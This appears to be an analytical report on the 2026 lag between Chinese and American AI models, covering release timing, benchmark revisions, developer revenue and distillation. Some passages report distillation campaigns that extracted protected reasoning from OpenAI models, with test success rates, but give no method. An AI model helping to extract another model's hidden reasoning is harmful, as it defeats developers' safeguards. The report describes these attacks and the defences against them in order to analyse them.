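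Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from its own architecture rather than from distillation. 佘 lists the innovations, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a way for the model to handle long inputs with less computation. These are real engineering achievements, but they don't show where the training examples came from, because a developer can invent a better architecture and still train it on Claude's answers.

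### A rough experiment in the autumn of 2026

American developers tightened their safeguards during 2026. They look for unusual patterns of use, ban groups of linked accounts, check some customers more carefully, share warnings with each other and protect their models' reasoning. OpenAI now bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and the number rose markedly over the summer. The protections also cause problems for ordinary customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad run continue longer.

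佘 considered Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models come entirely from distillation. If Chinese developers depended mainly on new outputs from American models, their progress should have stalled once the safeguards worked. It seemed to stall for about three months after Kimi K3 in July, when they released only fast, cheap "Flash" models while the Americans released one flagship after another. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came near the frontier again.

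The 99-day quiet period between K3 and K3.1 Pro is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. In 2025, 129 days passed between Qwen3-235B in July and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, each of which set a new Chinese high on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot also usually takes about six months between major releases.

K3.1 Pro's success is also only weak evidence that Moonshot can do without distillation. Moonshot built it from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned from Claude. Bans don't remove answers that a developer has already saved. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also describes a campaign that began in the first week of July to extract protected reasoning from the company's models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot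 but offered no hard evidence.

The safeguards weren't very tight yet, either. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 25 days after K3.1 Pro launched.

The episode shows that a Chinese developer with a strong base model could make substantial progress in three months, despite more bans and considerable public attention. Chinese developers can therefore probably advance without a constant supply of new answers from American models. The episode doesn't show whether they could train their next generation of models as quickly without any such answers.

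Some evidence of a slowdown has appeared since then. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the safeguards were partly responsible for delaying Z.AI's GLM-5.5, as The Business Times reported. But the US rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November, two days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule can't explain the quiet months before K3.1 Pro, but it will make any later slowdown hard to attribute. A better test would compare Chinese developers that lost only their access to American models with ones that lost only chips, but so far many are losing both.

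### What happens to k without distillation

If American developers blocked distillation completely, k would fall by the share that distillation provides. That share is unknown, so the table covers several values, using the same illustrative starting point as before (k = 1 and a lag of 6.9 months).

| Distillation's share of k | k after losing it | Lag after one year (months) | Lag after three years (months) | Eventual lag (months) |
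|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.9 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 25 percent | 0.75 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 9.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| 75 percent | 0.25 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 27.4 |

Even if distillation provides half of k, losing it adds less than three months to the lag in the first year. The uncertainty in one model's score can be larger than that. The safeguards of late 2026 may therefore not show up clearly in the 2027 rankings, even if they work.

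The real effect would probably be smaller at first, because some extraction would continue and developers would still have their saved answers, though these would lose value as frontier models improve. Chinese developers could also move the engineers and chips they now use for copying into their own research, which would raise h. To offset the loss of a quarter of k, h would have to rise from 6 points a year to 8, and to offset the loss of half it would have to reach 10, which would be difficult while chips are scarce.

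Chinese developers can also distill each other's models. Moonshot publishes its weights, so a company that loses access to Claude can distill Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. This would help weaker Chinese developers stay close to Moonshot, but it wouldn't bring Moonshot any closer to the American frontier.

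## How does the timing of model releases change the lag?

The lag between American and Chinese models grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. It can therefore rise for months while Chinese researchers are making good progress, then fall by months on the day of a release.

### The arithmetic of the sawtooth

Suppose a Chinese flagship matches an American model that came out two months earlier, and its developer releases a new flagship every six months. The lag is two months on launch day, five months halfway through the interval, and eight months just before the next launch. If L is the lag at launch and T is the interval between launches, then

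average lag = L + T/2

peak lag = L + T

With L = 2 and T = 6, the average lag is 5 months and the peak is 8. If the interval between releases stretches to 12 months and each new model is still two months behind at launch, the average rises to 8 months and the peak to 14. Chinese models would be just as good at launch as before, but their users would spend most of the year with a much older model.

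Most articles about a model appear on launch day, when the lag is shortest. A list of launch-day lags therefore makes a country look closer than it usually is. The sawtooth also makes it hard to tell whether a lag is steady. With a six-month interval, the lag in this example is between five and nine months only half the time. With a 12-month interval, it is in that range only a third of the time, even though it averages eight months.

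An American launch has no immediate effect on the lag, because the lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese score, and a later American model can't change that date. The launch does immediately change the gap in points. In a month with several American launches and no Chinese ones, the gap can therefore jump while the lag grows by only a month.

In practice, a new Chinese model doesn't always reduce the lag. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was 3.3 months when Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 set a Chinese record in December but didn't pass the next American score, so the lag kept growing. It reached 9.4 months in late January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 cut it to 5.7. It then grew to 8.4 months, even though Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM-5.1 both set Chinese records, before Kimi K2.6 cut it to 5.0 in April. The daily lag averaged 6.6 months from the Qwen3-235B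 launch to the K2.6 launch.

### Several developers at staggered dates

A country's lag depends on its best model, whichever developer made it. If n equally good developers each release a flagship every T months and space their launches evenly, the country gets a new flagship every T/n months. Its lag is L months just after a launch and rises to L + T/n just before the next, with an average of L + T/(2n). L is two months throughout the table.

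| Number of developers | Average and peak if each releases every 6 months | Average and peak if each releases every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 8 months | 8 and 14 months |
| 2 | 3.5 and 5 | 5 and 8 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 6 |
| 4 | 2.75 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 5 |

Four equally good developers that each release once a year would keep the lag shorter than one that releases twice a year. Chinese developers aren't equally good, however, and the weaker ones shorten the lag more when the leader releases less often. Suppose the leading Chinese developer's models are two months behind at launch, while the second-best developer's model is five months behind and comes out halfway between the leader's releases. If the leader releases every six months, the lag is five months by then, so the second developer's model doesn't shorten it. If the leader releases once a year, the lag has reached eight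 months, so the same model cuts it to five and lowers the average for the year from 8 months to 6.5.

Launches also bunch together. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) records that the three leading open-weight models, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, all came out in the same week of April. A country gets little more from three launches in a week than from the best of them. The timing worked better in June, when Z.AI released GLM-5.2 about two months after Kimi K2.6 and a month before Kimi K3. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index to K2.6's 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The best American model to have reached that level first was GPT-5.4, 3.4 months earlier, by the count in yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

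Staggering releases doesn't protect against a problem that affects every developer at once. If a chip shortage doubles all the intervals between releases, the lag gets longer however evenly the releases are spaced.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in days

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured the lag's sawtooth pattern in days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, the exam-design method that CAISI also uses.

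Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. But Moonshot's customers had been using the model since 23 October, which gives a lag of 52 days. The October date is better for judging what Moonshot could build, while the November date suits a company that wants to run the model on its own machines.

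Raschka also found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. The other figures in the table come from subtracting days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 as a service | 84 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | 95 |
| 22 October | Last day before K3.1 Pro | up to 182 |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro as a service | 52 |
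| 4 November | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights | 64 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 |
| 3 December | No new leader among open-weight models | 93 |

The figure for 22 October is a maximum because another Chinese model may have passed K3 by then. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 44 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index used at the time. The best open-weight model before K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, so it must have scored 46, two points more than K3. Even so, K3.1 Pro probably cut the lag by around four months in a day, and by early December the lag had increased again by a third of that amount.

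These lags are shorter than the four to eight months that most evaluators found in 2026, partly because Raschka reports them for launch days. Measured from K3's launch as a service to K3.1 Pro's launch, the average lag could have been as high as 133 days, or 4.4 months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap in points

On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model at launch and 12 points behind four days later. The gap grew because of a change in the index, not an American launch. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 and rescored the same models. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while K3.1 Pro dropped from 55 to 46. GPT-6 Astra went from 2 points below K3.1 Pro to 11 points above it.

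| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 23 October | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| 9 November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 46 | about 19 |
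| 8 December | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax-M4, 47 | 18 |

Version 5 of the index gives more weight to work that K3.1 Pro does badly. K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 59 for Opus 5.5, and 37 percent on difficult exam questions, compared with 68 for Opus. It was also well behind on research-level physics and on a private coding test, where the best open-weight model scored 28 percent and Opus 46. When each difference is multiplied by the test's weight in the index, these four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points. Version 5 also dropped a test of office work on which K3.1 Pro had nearly tied with Opus.

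Version 5 is probably the better measure, because 60 percent of it uses private questions or answers that developers can't train on. If so, K3.1 Pro was never as close as the 3-point gap suggested. But the change in the gap from 3 to 12 points doesn't measure progress in either country between 23 and 27 October.

The next increase in the gap was real and came from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's score as 65, which put K3.1 Pro about 19 points behind. The gap of 11 to 12 points that EconoTimes reported on 4 December seems to be October's figure, from before that release. By 8 December MiniMax-M4 had narrowly passed K3.1 Pro as the top Chinese model, 18 points behind Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten, as 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported.

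The same article says the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind in January, but that figure and December's 18 come from different sets of tests. Earlier revisions had large effects too. Between 30 April and 17 June, Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 points to 43 although the model hadn't changed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2 points below it to 1 point above. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major launches, but that the frontier was moving too fast to keep waiting. An index has to change when models begin to get nearly everything right. Tracking the gap over time therefore requires scores from a single version, or a scale like the Progress Index that is meant to connect versions.

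### How often each side releases

Taken one at a time, the leading American companies don't release much more often than Moonshot.

| Developer | Models | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6, K3, K3.1 Pro | 82, 83, 87, 99 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |

Three American companies work near the frontier, and their launches happened to be well spread out in the autumn of 2026. 佘 recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were out by the end of the month. Gemini 4 Argon followed in October, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, for a total of six strong models in eleven weeks. China's only launch of comparable strength in that time was K3.1 Pro.

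Not all of those releases advanced the frontier in every skill. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on the general index but nothing on a separate index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3 points on the coding index, mainly because it more often omitted key facts when answering questions about code.

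Frequent American launches could also slightly lengthen the launch-day lags measured for Chinese models, even if Chinese developers keep pace. Large jumps in the American scores make these lags look shorter, and frequent launches make the jumps smaller.

### Delays in China

Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessors. One of the sources said that safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and that the new American rule on renting chips could push the launch from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

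On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built from a 750-billion-parameter model it already had. The company says changes to the architecture let GLM-5.4 perform like a model three or four times as large. GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, 10 points more than GLM-5.3 scored in October, a big improvement for a stopgap. But K3.1 Pro had already scored 46, so GLM-5.4 did not shorten China's lag.

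Moonshot expects the loss of all its overseas computing power to at least double its six-month interval between major releases, according to the same story. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind at launch. If no other Chinese model shortened the lag in the meantime, it would grow to 234 days, or almost eight months, by the time a successor arrived six months later. If the successor took a year, the lag would reach 417 days, or nearly 14 months. The average lag between the two releases would be 7.7 months with a one-year interval, up from 4.7 months with a six-month interval.

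Moonshot may be able to prevent the lag from climbing uninterrupted for a whole year if it can keep improving a model through reinforcement learning. It has released a better model roughly every three months, so the six-month figure must leave out some of the smaller upgrades. K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3, shortened the lag a great deal. But reinforcement learning also takes chips, so a severe shortage would probably slow the upgrades.

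A developer short of chips can delay a release until it finishes the planned computation, which raises T, or release a weaker model on schedule, which raises L. Under the earlier rule of thumb, losing half its computing power adds 3.6 months to the lag. Stretching the interval between releases from six months to 12 adds three months to the average lag. Adding the two figures together could count the same shortage twice.

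### Models that developers hold back

Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. The lag between what the two sides have internally is

internal lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If six weeks is typical for American developers and Moonshot waits only one week (a guess), K3.1 Pro's lag rises from 52 days to 87 when measured from when each company's staff first had the model. This internal lag matters most for judging which country has the stronger research tools or cyberweapons, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

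A constant release delay adds the same amount to every comparison, so it barely distorts the trend, but a change in the delay can create a false one. If American companies began holding models for three months instead of six weeks, the public frontier would not advance for about seven weeks. A Chinese model released soon afterwards might look seven weeks closer to the frontier, even though neither side's research had changed speed.

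Chinese developers may start holding models back too. EconoTimes describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three release tiers based on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier. If the document is genuine, another company's launch could change a finished DeepSeek model's tier, and therefore what DeepSeek is willing to publish.

Competition can also hurry a release. A developer with a nearly finished model can usually improve it with another month of training and testing. But once a rival launches something better than its current product, the developer loses customers while it waits, so it has a reason to ship early. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1. But Altman had already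 said on 17 January that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so R1 can't have hurried it by much.

The launches of November 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and OpenAI followed eight days later. Each company may have been responding to the previous launch, but training takes months, so a rival's launch could have changed only the final few weeks of the schedule. A strong launch can also delay a rival's release, since a company whose model would come second may prefer to keep training it.

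Releasing a model early changes the sawtooth less than it seems to. Suppose Moonshot would normally launch a model two months behind the frontier, but ships it a month early to answer a competitor. If the unfinished model still matches the same American one, the lag at launch is one month instead of two. But if the next model arrives on its original date, the gap between the two launches grows from six months to seven, and the lag still peaks at eight months. If losing a month of training leaves the early model below the American score it was meant to reach, the lag may not fall to one month.

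## Can low-priced open models and closed models both pay for their successors?

Developers can keep releasing new models only if someone pays for them. The American companies earn far more than the Chinese ones, but both still depend on investors as well as customers.

A developer spends money on chips and staff, trains a model, and sells access to it. A better model attracts more customers or commands a higher price, which helps pay for the next one. A weaker model usually has to be cheap, so it leaves less money for its successor. Investors can cover the shortfall as long as they expect a profit later.

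Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of AI use a year, spends $600 million running the model for customers, and has $400 million left. If the next model costs $1 billion to develop, investors must supply $600 million. If revenue, running costs and development costs all triple, the developer has $1.2 billion left and needs $3 billion, so investors must supply $1.8 billion. Even fast growth doesn't end the dependence on investors unless revenue grows faster than development costs or the developer keeps more of each dollar of revenue.

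AI companies find it harder to raise their margins than ordinary software companies do. An app costs almost nothing extra to run for its ten-millionth user, but a model uses computing power and electricity for every word it writes, as *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, points out.

### What each side earns and spends

By August 2026, Anthropic had more than $65 billion in annualised revenue, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). For the same month, Z.AI reported annualised revenue of $1.6 billion and MiniMax more than $800 million, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates about $1 billion for Moonshot. Together, these three Chinese developers had about a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue.

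The Chinese companies report "ARR", which can mean either recurring subscription income or recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. 晚点LatePost notes that Z.AI and MiniMax haven't said clearly which they use. Z.AI's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, or about $142 million. If Z.AI's $1.6 billion ARR is recent revenue multiplied up, the company earned almost as much in August alone as in the whole first half of the year.

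In the first half of the year, Z.AI's adjusted loss was about $2 for every dollar of revenue and MiniMax's was $2.50, according to accounts reported by 北京商报. Z.AI's trend looks healthier, since its revenue was five times that of a year earlier and its loss grew by only 12 percent. MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled, but its loss more than doubled.

The table adds fundraising and investment figures from Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, a Moody's forecast in Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026), and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for investments such as data centres.

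| Measure | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, August 2026 | Anthropic: over $65 billion | Z.AI: $1.6 billion; Moonshot: about $1 billion; MiniMax: over $0.8 billion |
| Money start-ups raised, first quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: about $172 billion | All AI start-ups: $16.2 billion |
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2026 | Six companies: over $785 billion | $140–165 billion |
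| Free cash flow of large technology companies, first half of 2026 | Five companies: $14 billion | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu: about −$2.4 billion |

The United States spends about five times as much as China on data centres and other equipment, a much smaller gap than the one in developers' revenue. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI with profits from shopping, advertising and games, but Rhodium Group warns that weak consumer spending in China is reducing those profits.

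American companies are stretching their finances too. The five in the table had $191 billion of free cash flow in 2025 and borrowed $163 billion in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and on selling shares. The American build-out is therefore more exposed to a fall in the bond market, and the Chinese one to a fall in the Hong Kong stock market.

### What one agent job costs

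Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison noted that this is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as K3.1 Pro.

An agent reads much more than it writes, because the harness sends the growing record of the job back to the model at every step. Suppose a programming job takes two million tokens of input and 200,000 of output. K3.1 Pro's bill is $4 plus $2, or $6, and Fable 5.2's is $16 plus $8, or $24. (Developers give discounts for repeated input, which would lower both bills.)

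Some attempts fail, and someone or something has to check each one. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the customer keeps trying until one works, then on average

cost per finished job = (model's bill + cost of checking) / success rate

The success rates in the table are invented, to show when the better model is worth its price.

| Job | Success rate, K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 | Cost of checking each attempt | Cost per finished job, K3.1 Pro | Cost per finished job, Fable 5.2 |
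|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with automatic tests | 90% and 95% | $0 | $6.67 | $25.26 |
| Moderately hard, with automatic tests | 50% and 80% | $0 | $12 | $30 |
| Moderately hard, checked by a person for 24 minutes | 50% and 80% | $24 | $60 | $60 |
| Moderately hard, checked by a person for an hour | 50% and 80% | $60 | $132 | $105 |
| Very hard, with automatic tests | 10% and 60% | $0 | $60 | $40 |

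When checking is free, the cheaper model costs less per successful task unless it succeeds less than a quarter as often as the expensive one. When a person who costs $60 an hour must check each attempt, the cost of their time soon matters more than the price of tokens. An undetected mistake can cost more than either, for example if an agent sends customers the wrong invoices.

The formula understates the cost of using the cheap model, because attempts at the same job aren't fully independent. A company can avoid repeated failures by trying the cheap model once and passing only the jobs it fails to the expensive one, which means buying from both sides. For the moderately hard job with automatic tests, this costs $6 plus half of $30, or $21, if Fable 5.2 does as well on those failures as on other jobs.

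K3.1 Pro may also use more tokens. On the Artificial Analysis index, it wrote roughly 1.7 times as many as comparable models. If it did the same here, the bill would rise from $6 to about $7.40.

### Who uses Chinese models, and for what

American companies often choose Chinese models for high-volume or routine work. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used GLM-5.2 for calendars, documents and email before switching to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks. It also describes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads, said more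 than 90 percent of users don't need Anthropic's best models and only want something "good enough".

Moonshot depends on foreign customers. Its overseas revenue passed its domestic revenue in February 2026, and more than 70 percent of its new users after K3's launch came from outside China, according to Sacra.

The usual evidence that Chinese models are winning covers only a small part of the market. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many different models, where the five most popular models in the month to late July were all Chinese. *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts OpenRouter's traffic at just over 20 trillion tokens a week, while Cloutier and colleagues put traffic at Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, at more than 40 trillion a day. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch to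 a cheaper model, so it probably attracts customers who care a lot about price. Its figures exclude direct purchases from developers, such as a bank buying Claude from Anthropic.

Token share also differs from revenue share. If Chinese models produced 60 percent of all tokens at a quarter of the American price, their developers would receive about 27 percent of the revenue. Wing VC acknowledges that Anthropic and Google earn more per token.

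### How an open-weight developer gets paid

A cloud company could sell access to an open-weight model and pay the developer nothing. Moonshot tries to prevent this in its licence for Kimi K3. The licence, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over 12 months. A company that uses K3 only internally doesn't need an agreement, according to TechInformed.

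Moonshot has asked for up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The talks were at an early stage in August 2026, but Moonshot had already signed similar deals with smaller cloud companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. Alibaba is seeking the same kind of agreement for its own open model.

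These deals suit a developer that is short of chips. If a cloud company sells $10 of Kimi use that costs $6 to run, a 30 percent share gives Moonshot $3 and leaves the cloud company $1. Moonshot would keep $4 if it served the customer itself, but it would need the chips. It had to suspend new subscriptions after K3's launch because demand came close to its capacity. Several of Moonshot's partners run K3 on their own chips. Together AI, for instance, uses data centres in the United States, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

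A revenue share also makes price wars less likely. In the example, the cloud company would lose money at prices below about $8.60, compared with $6 if it owed Moonshot nothing. At first, most companies that offered K3 charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output. 腾讯科技 found this surprising because the companies' costs differ, but it saw no evidence that Moonshot had set their prices.

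The licence is vulnerable because its contracts give the US government something to ban. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a model as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to block. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* explains that sanctions would apply more easily to a payment to Moonshot, because it is clearly a business transaction. One decision in Washington could cut off much of Moonshot's new income, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already said he might put the company on a trade blacklist.

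### Could the market stay divided?

Lambert expects closed models to dominate work where a person keeps bringing new problems, and open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. In Interconnects, he argues that closed models handle unfamiliar requests better than their benchmark scores suggest. Their developers can also learn from how people use products such as Claude Code, and train the next model on similar work. This would strengthen the loop in which revenue from one model funds the next, because the customers who pay most would also provide the most useful information for training.

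Cloutier and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence for this. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they selected. They attribute this preference to Anthropic's better products and the limits of benchmarks.

The division would only roughly follow national borders. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as K3.1 Pro, so an American developer is already competing for the cheaper work. Because of that competition, Chinese developers would have to rely more on customers who want to modify a model or keep their data on their own machines.

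The border between hard and routine work also moves. A job that only the best agent could do last year may now be within reach of a cheap one, so American developers need to keep finding new work that justifies a high price. If they do, the market can stay divided even as individual jobs pass from expensive models to cheap ones.

### Could open models destroy the leaders' profits?

A leading developer has a limited time to charge extra for a new ability. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a cheap rival matches it. A seven-month lead would repay the $5 billion with $2 billion to spare, while a three-month lead would recover only $3 billion.

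Cloutier and colleagues divided recent history into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They concluded that this time halves with each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

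Three eras are not enough to establish a trend, and the choice of benchmarks and starting models affects the result. Customers also don't all leave as soon as a cheaper model catches up. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue after May 2025, when open models were catching up fastest. Revenue isn't profit, but customers have kept paying for closed models despite competition from open ones.

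TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026) calls China's price cuts a deliberate strategy to undercut American developers by making AI a commodity. Moonshot did launch K3.1 Pro a third cheaper than K3, three months after running short of capacity, but the new price also matches a direct American competitor's, so ordinary competition explains it just as well. The companies' large losses don't show which explanation is right, because they include the cost of developing new models as well as any loss on running existing ones.

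If low prices did cut deeply into American profits, the lag could shrink or grow. American developers would have less money for new models, which would lower g, the speed of the frontier. But Chinese developers have even thinner margins, so a price war could lower h, the speed of their own progress, by more.

### Could Chinese developers run short of money or close their models?

Lambert predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have funding trouble, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later.

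Developers of low-priced open models have kept raising money so far. MiniMax set out in July to raise about $2 billion for computing and new models, even as its shares fell. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, calls this the company's most capital-intensive phase. Z.ai raised about $5 billion in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). Moonshot reportedly closed a funding round in October that valued it at about $50 billion, or 50 times its annualised revenue in August. It plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 and hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

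Z.AI's $5 billion could last into 2028 even if its losses tripled every year. Its adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to almost $600 million a year. Tripling would bring that to about $1.8 billion in 2027 and $5.3 billion in 2028, and the money would run out during 2028. Building its own data centres would use the money up faster, while a jump in revenue would make it last longer.

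The next round of fundraising could be harder. Z.AI's shares rose from HK$116 in January to HK$2,980 in late June, then fell to HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*. At the September price, the company has to sell about four times as many shares as in late June to raise the same amount. Rhodium Group thinks further expansion by Chinese AI companies depends on the stock market, and that even if the state invested more aggressively, the money would probably go to chips rather than to the developers of leading models.

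State support can also keep companies in business without making them profitable. Chinese industrial policy often subsidises a whole sector and lets many companies compete in it. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. AI developers in a similar position could survive for years but struggle to pay for a model that costs several times as much as the last.

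Developers that need more revenue could stop publishing their best weights, as Alibaba has already done with some models. Moonshot has reasons not to. According to Interconnected, it began publishing weights because its first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted so little interest. If Moonshot closed its next model, it would also lose the use of other companies' chips, as well as customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. A smaller step would be to remain the only seller of each new model for several months before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited only 12 days with K3.1 Pro.

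Closing the best Chinese models wouldn't make them worse, so China could stay the same distance behind the United States while open models fell further behind closed ones. Weaker Chinese developers would lose the chance to build on Moonshot's work.

### Phones, factories and services

China's government and companies are pushing to use AI widely, which doesn't always require the best model. Writing for Brookings, Kyle Chan describes a ByteDance and ZTE phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and voice assistants in cars from Nio, XPeng and BYD. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care. China had more than two million factory robots in 2024, five times as many as the United States.

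A lag may matter little for work that only requires a certain level of reliability. Suppose a factory needs an agent that can schedule repairs correctly 98 percent of the time. If Chinese models reach that level seven months after American ones, a factory that relies on Chinese models starts seven months later, and from then on a better model adds almost nothing. A lag matters more when one side's agents compete directly against the other's, as in cybersecurity.

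Wide use could also help Chinese developers improve their models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robots, strengthening both China's AI and its manufacturing. Factories can supply data about physical work that isn't available on the internet.

It isn't clear that China is ahead in using AI, though. CSIS compares surveys that contradict each other. One from 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. Major apps such as WeChat have also restricted access by the phones' assistants.

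Developers also don't earn equally from wide use. Alibaba and ByteDance can make money from the shopping, advertising and cloud services around an agent, even if they charge very little for the model. Moonshot has no comparable business and has to earn its money from the model. If most Chinese customers are satisfied with cheap agents, Alibaba and ByteDance, which can best afford to train a frontier model, may have the least commercial reason to do it.

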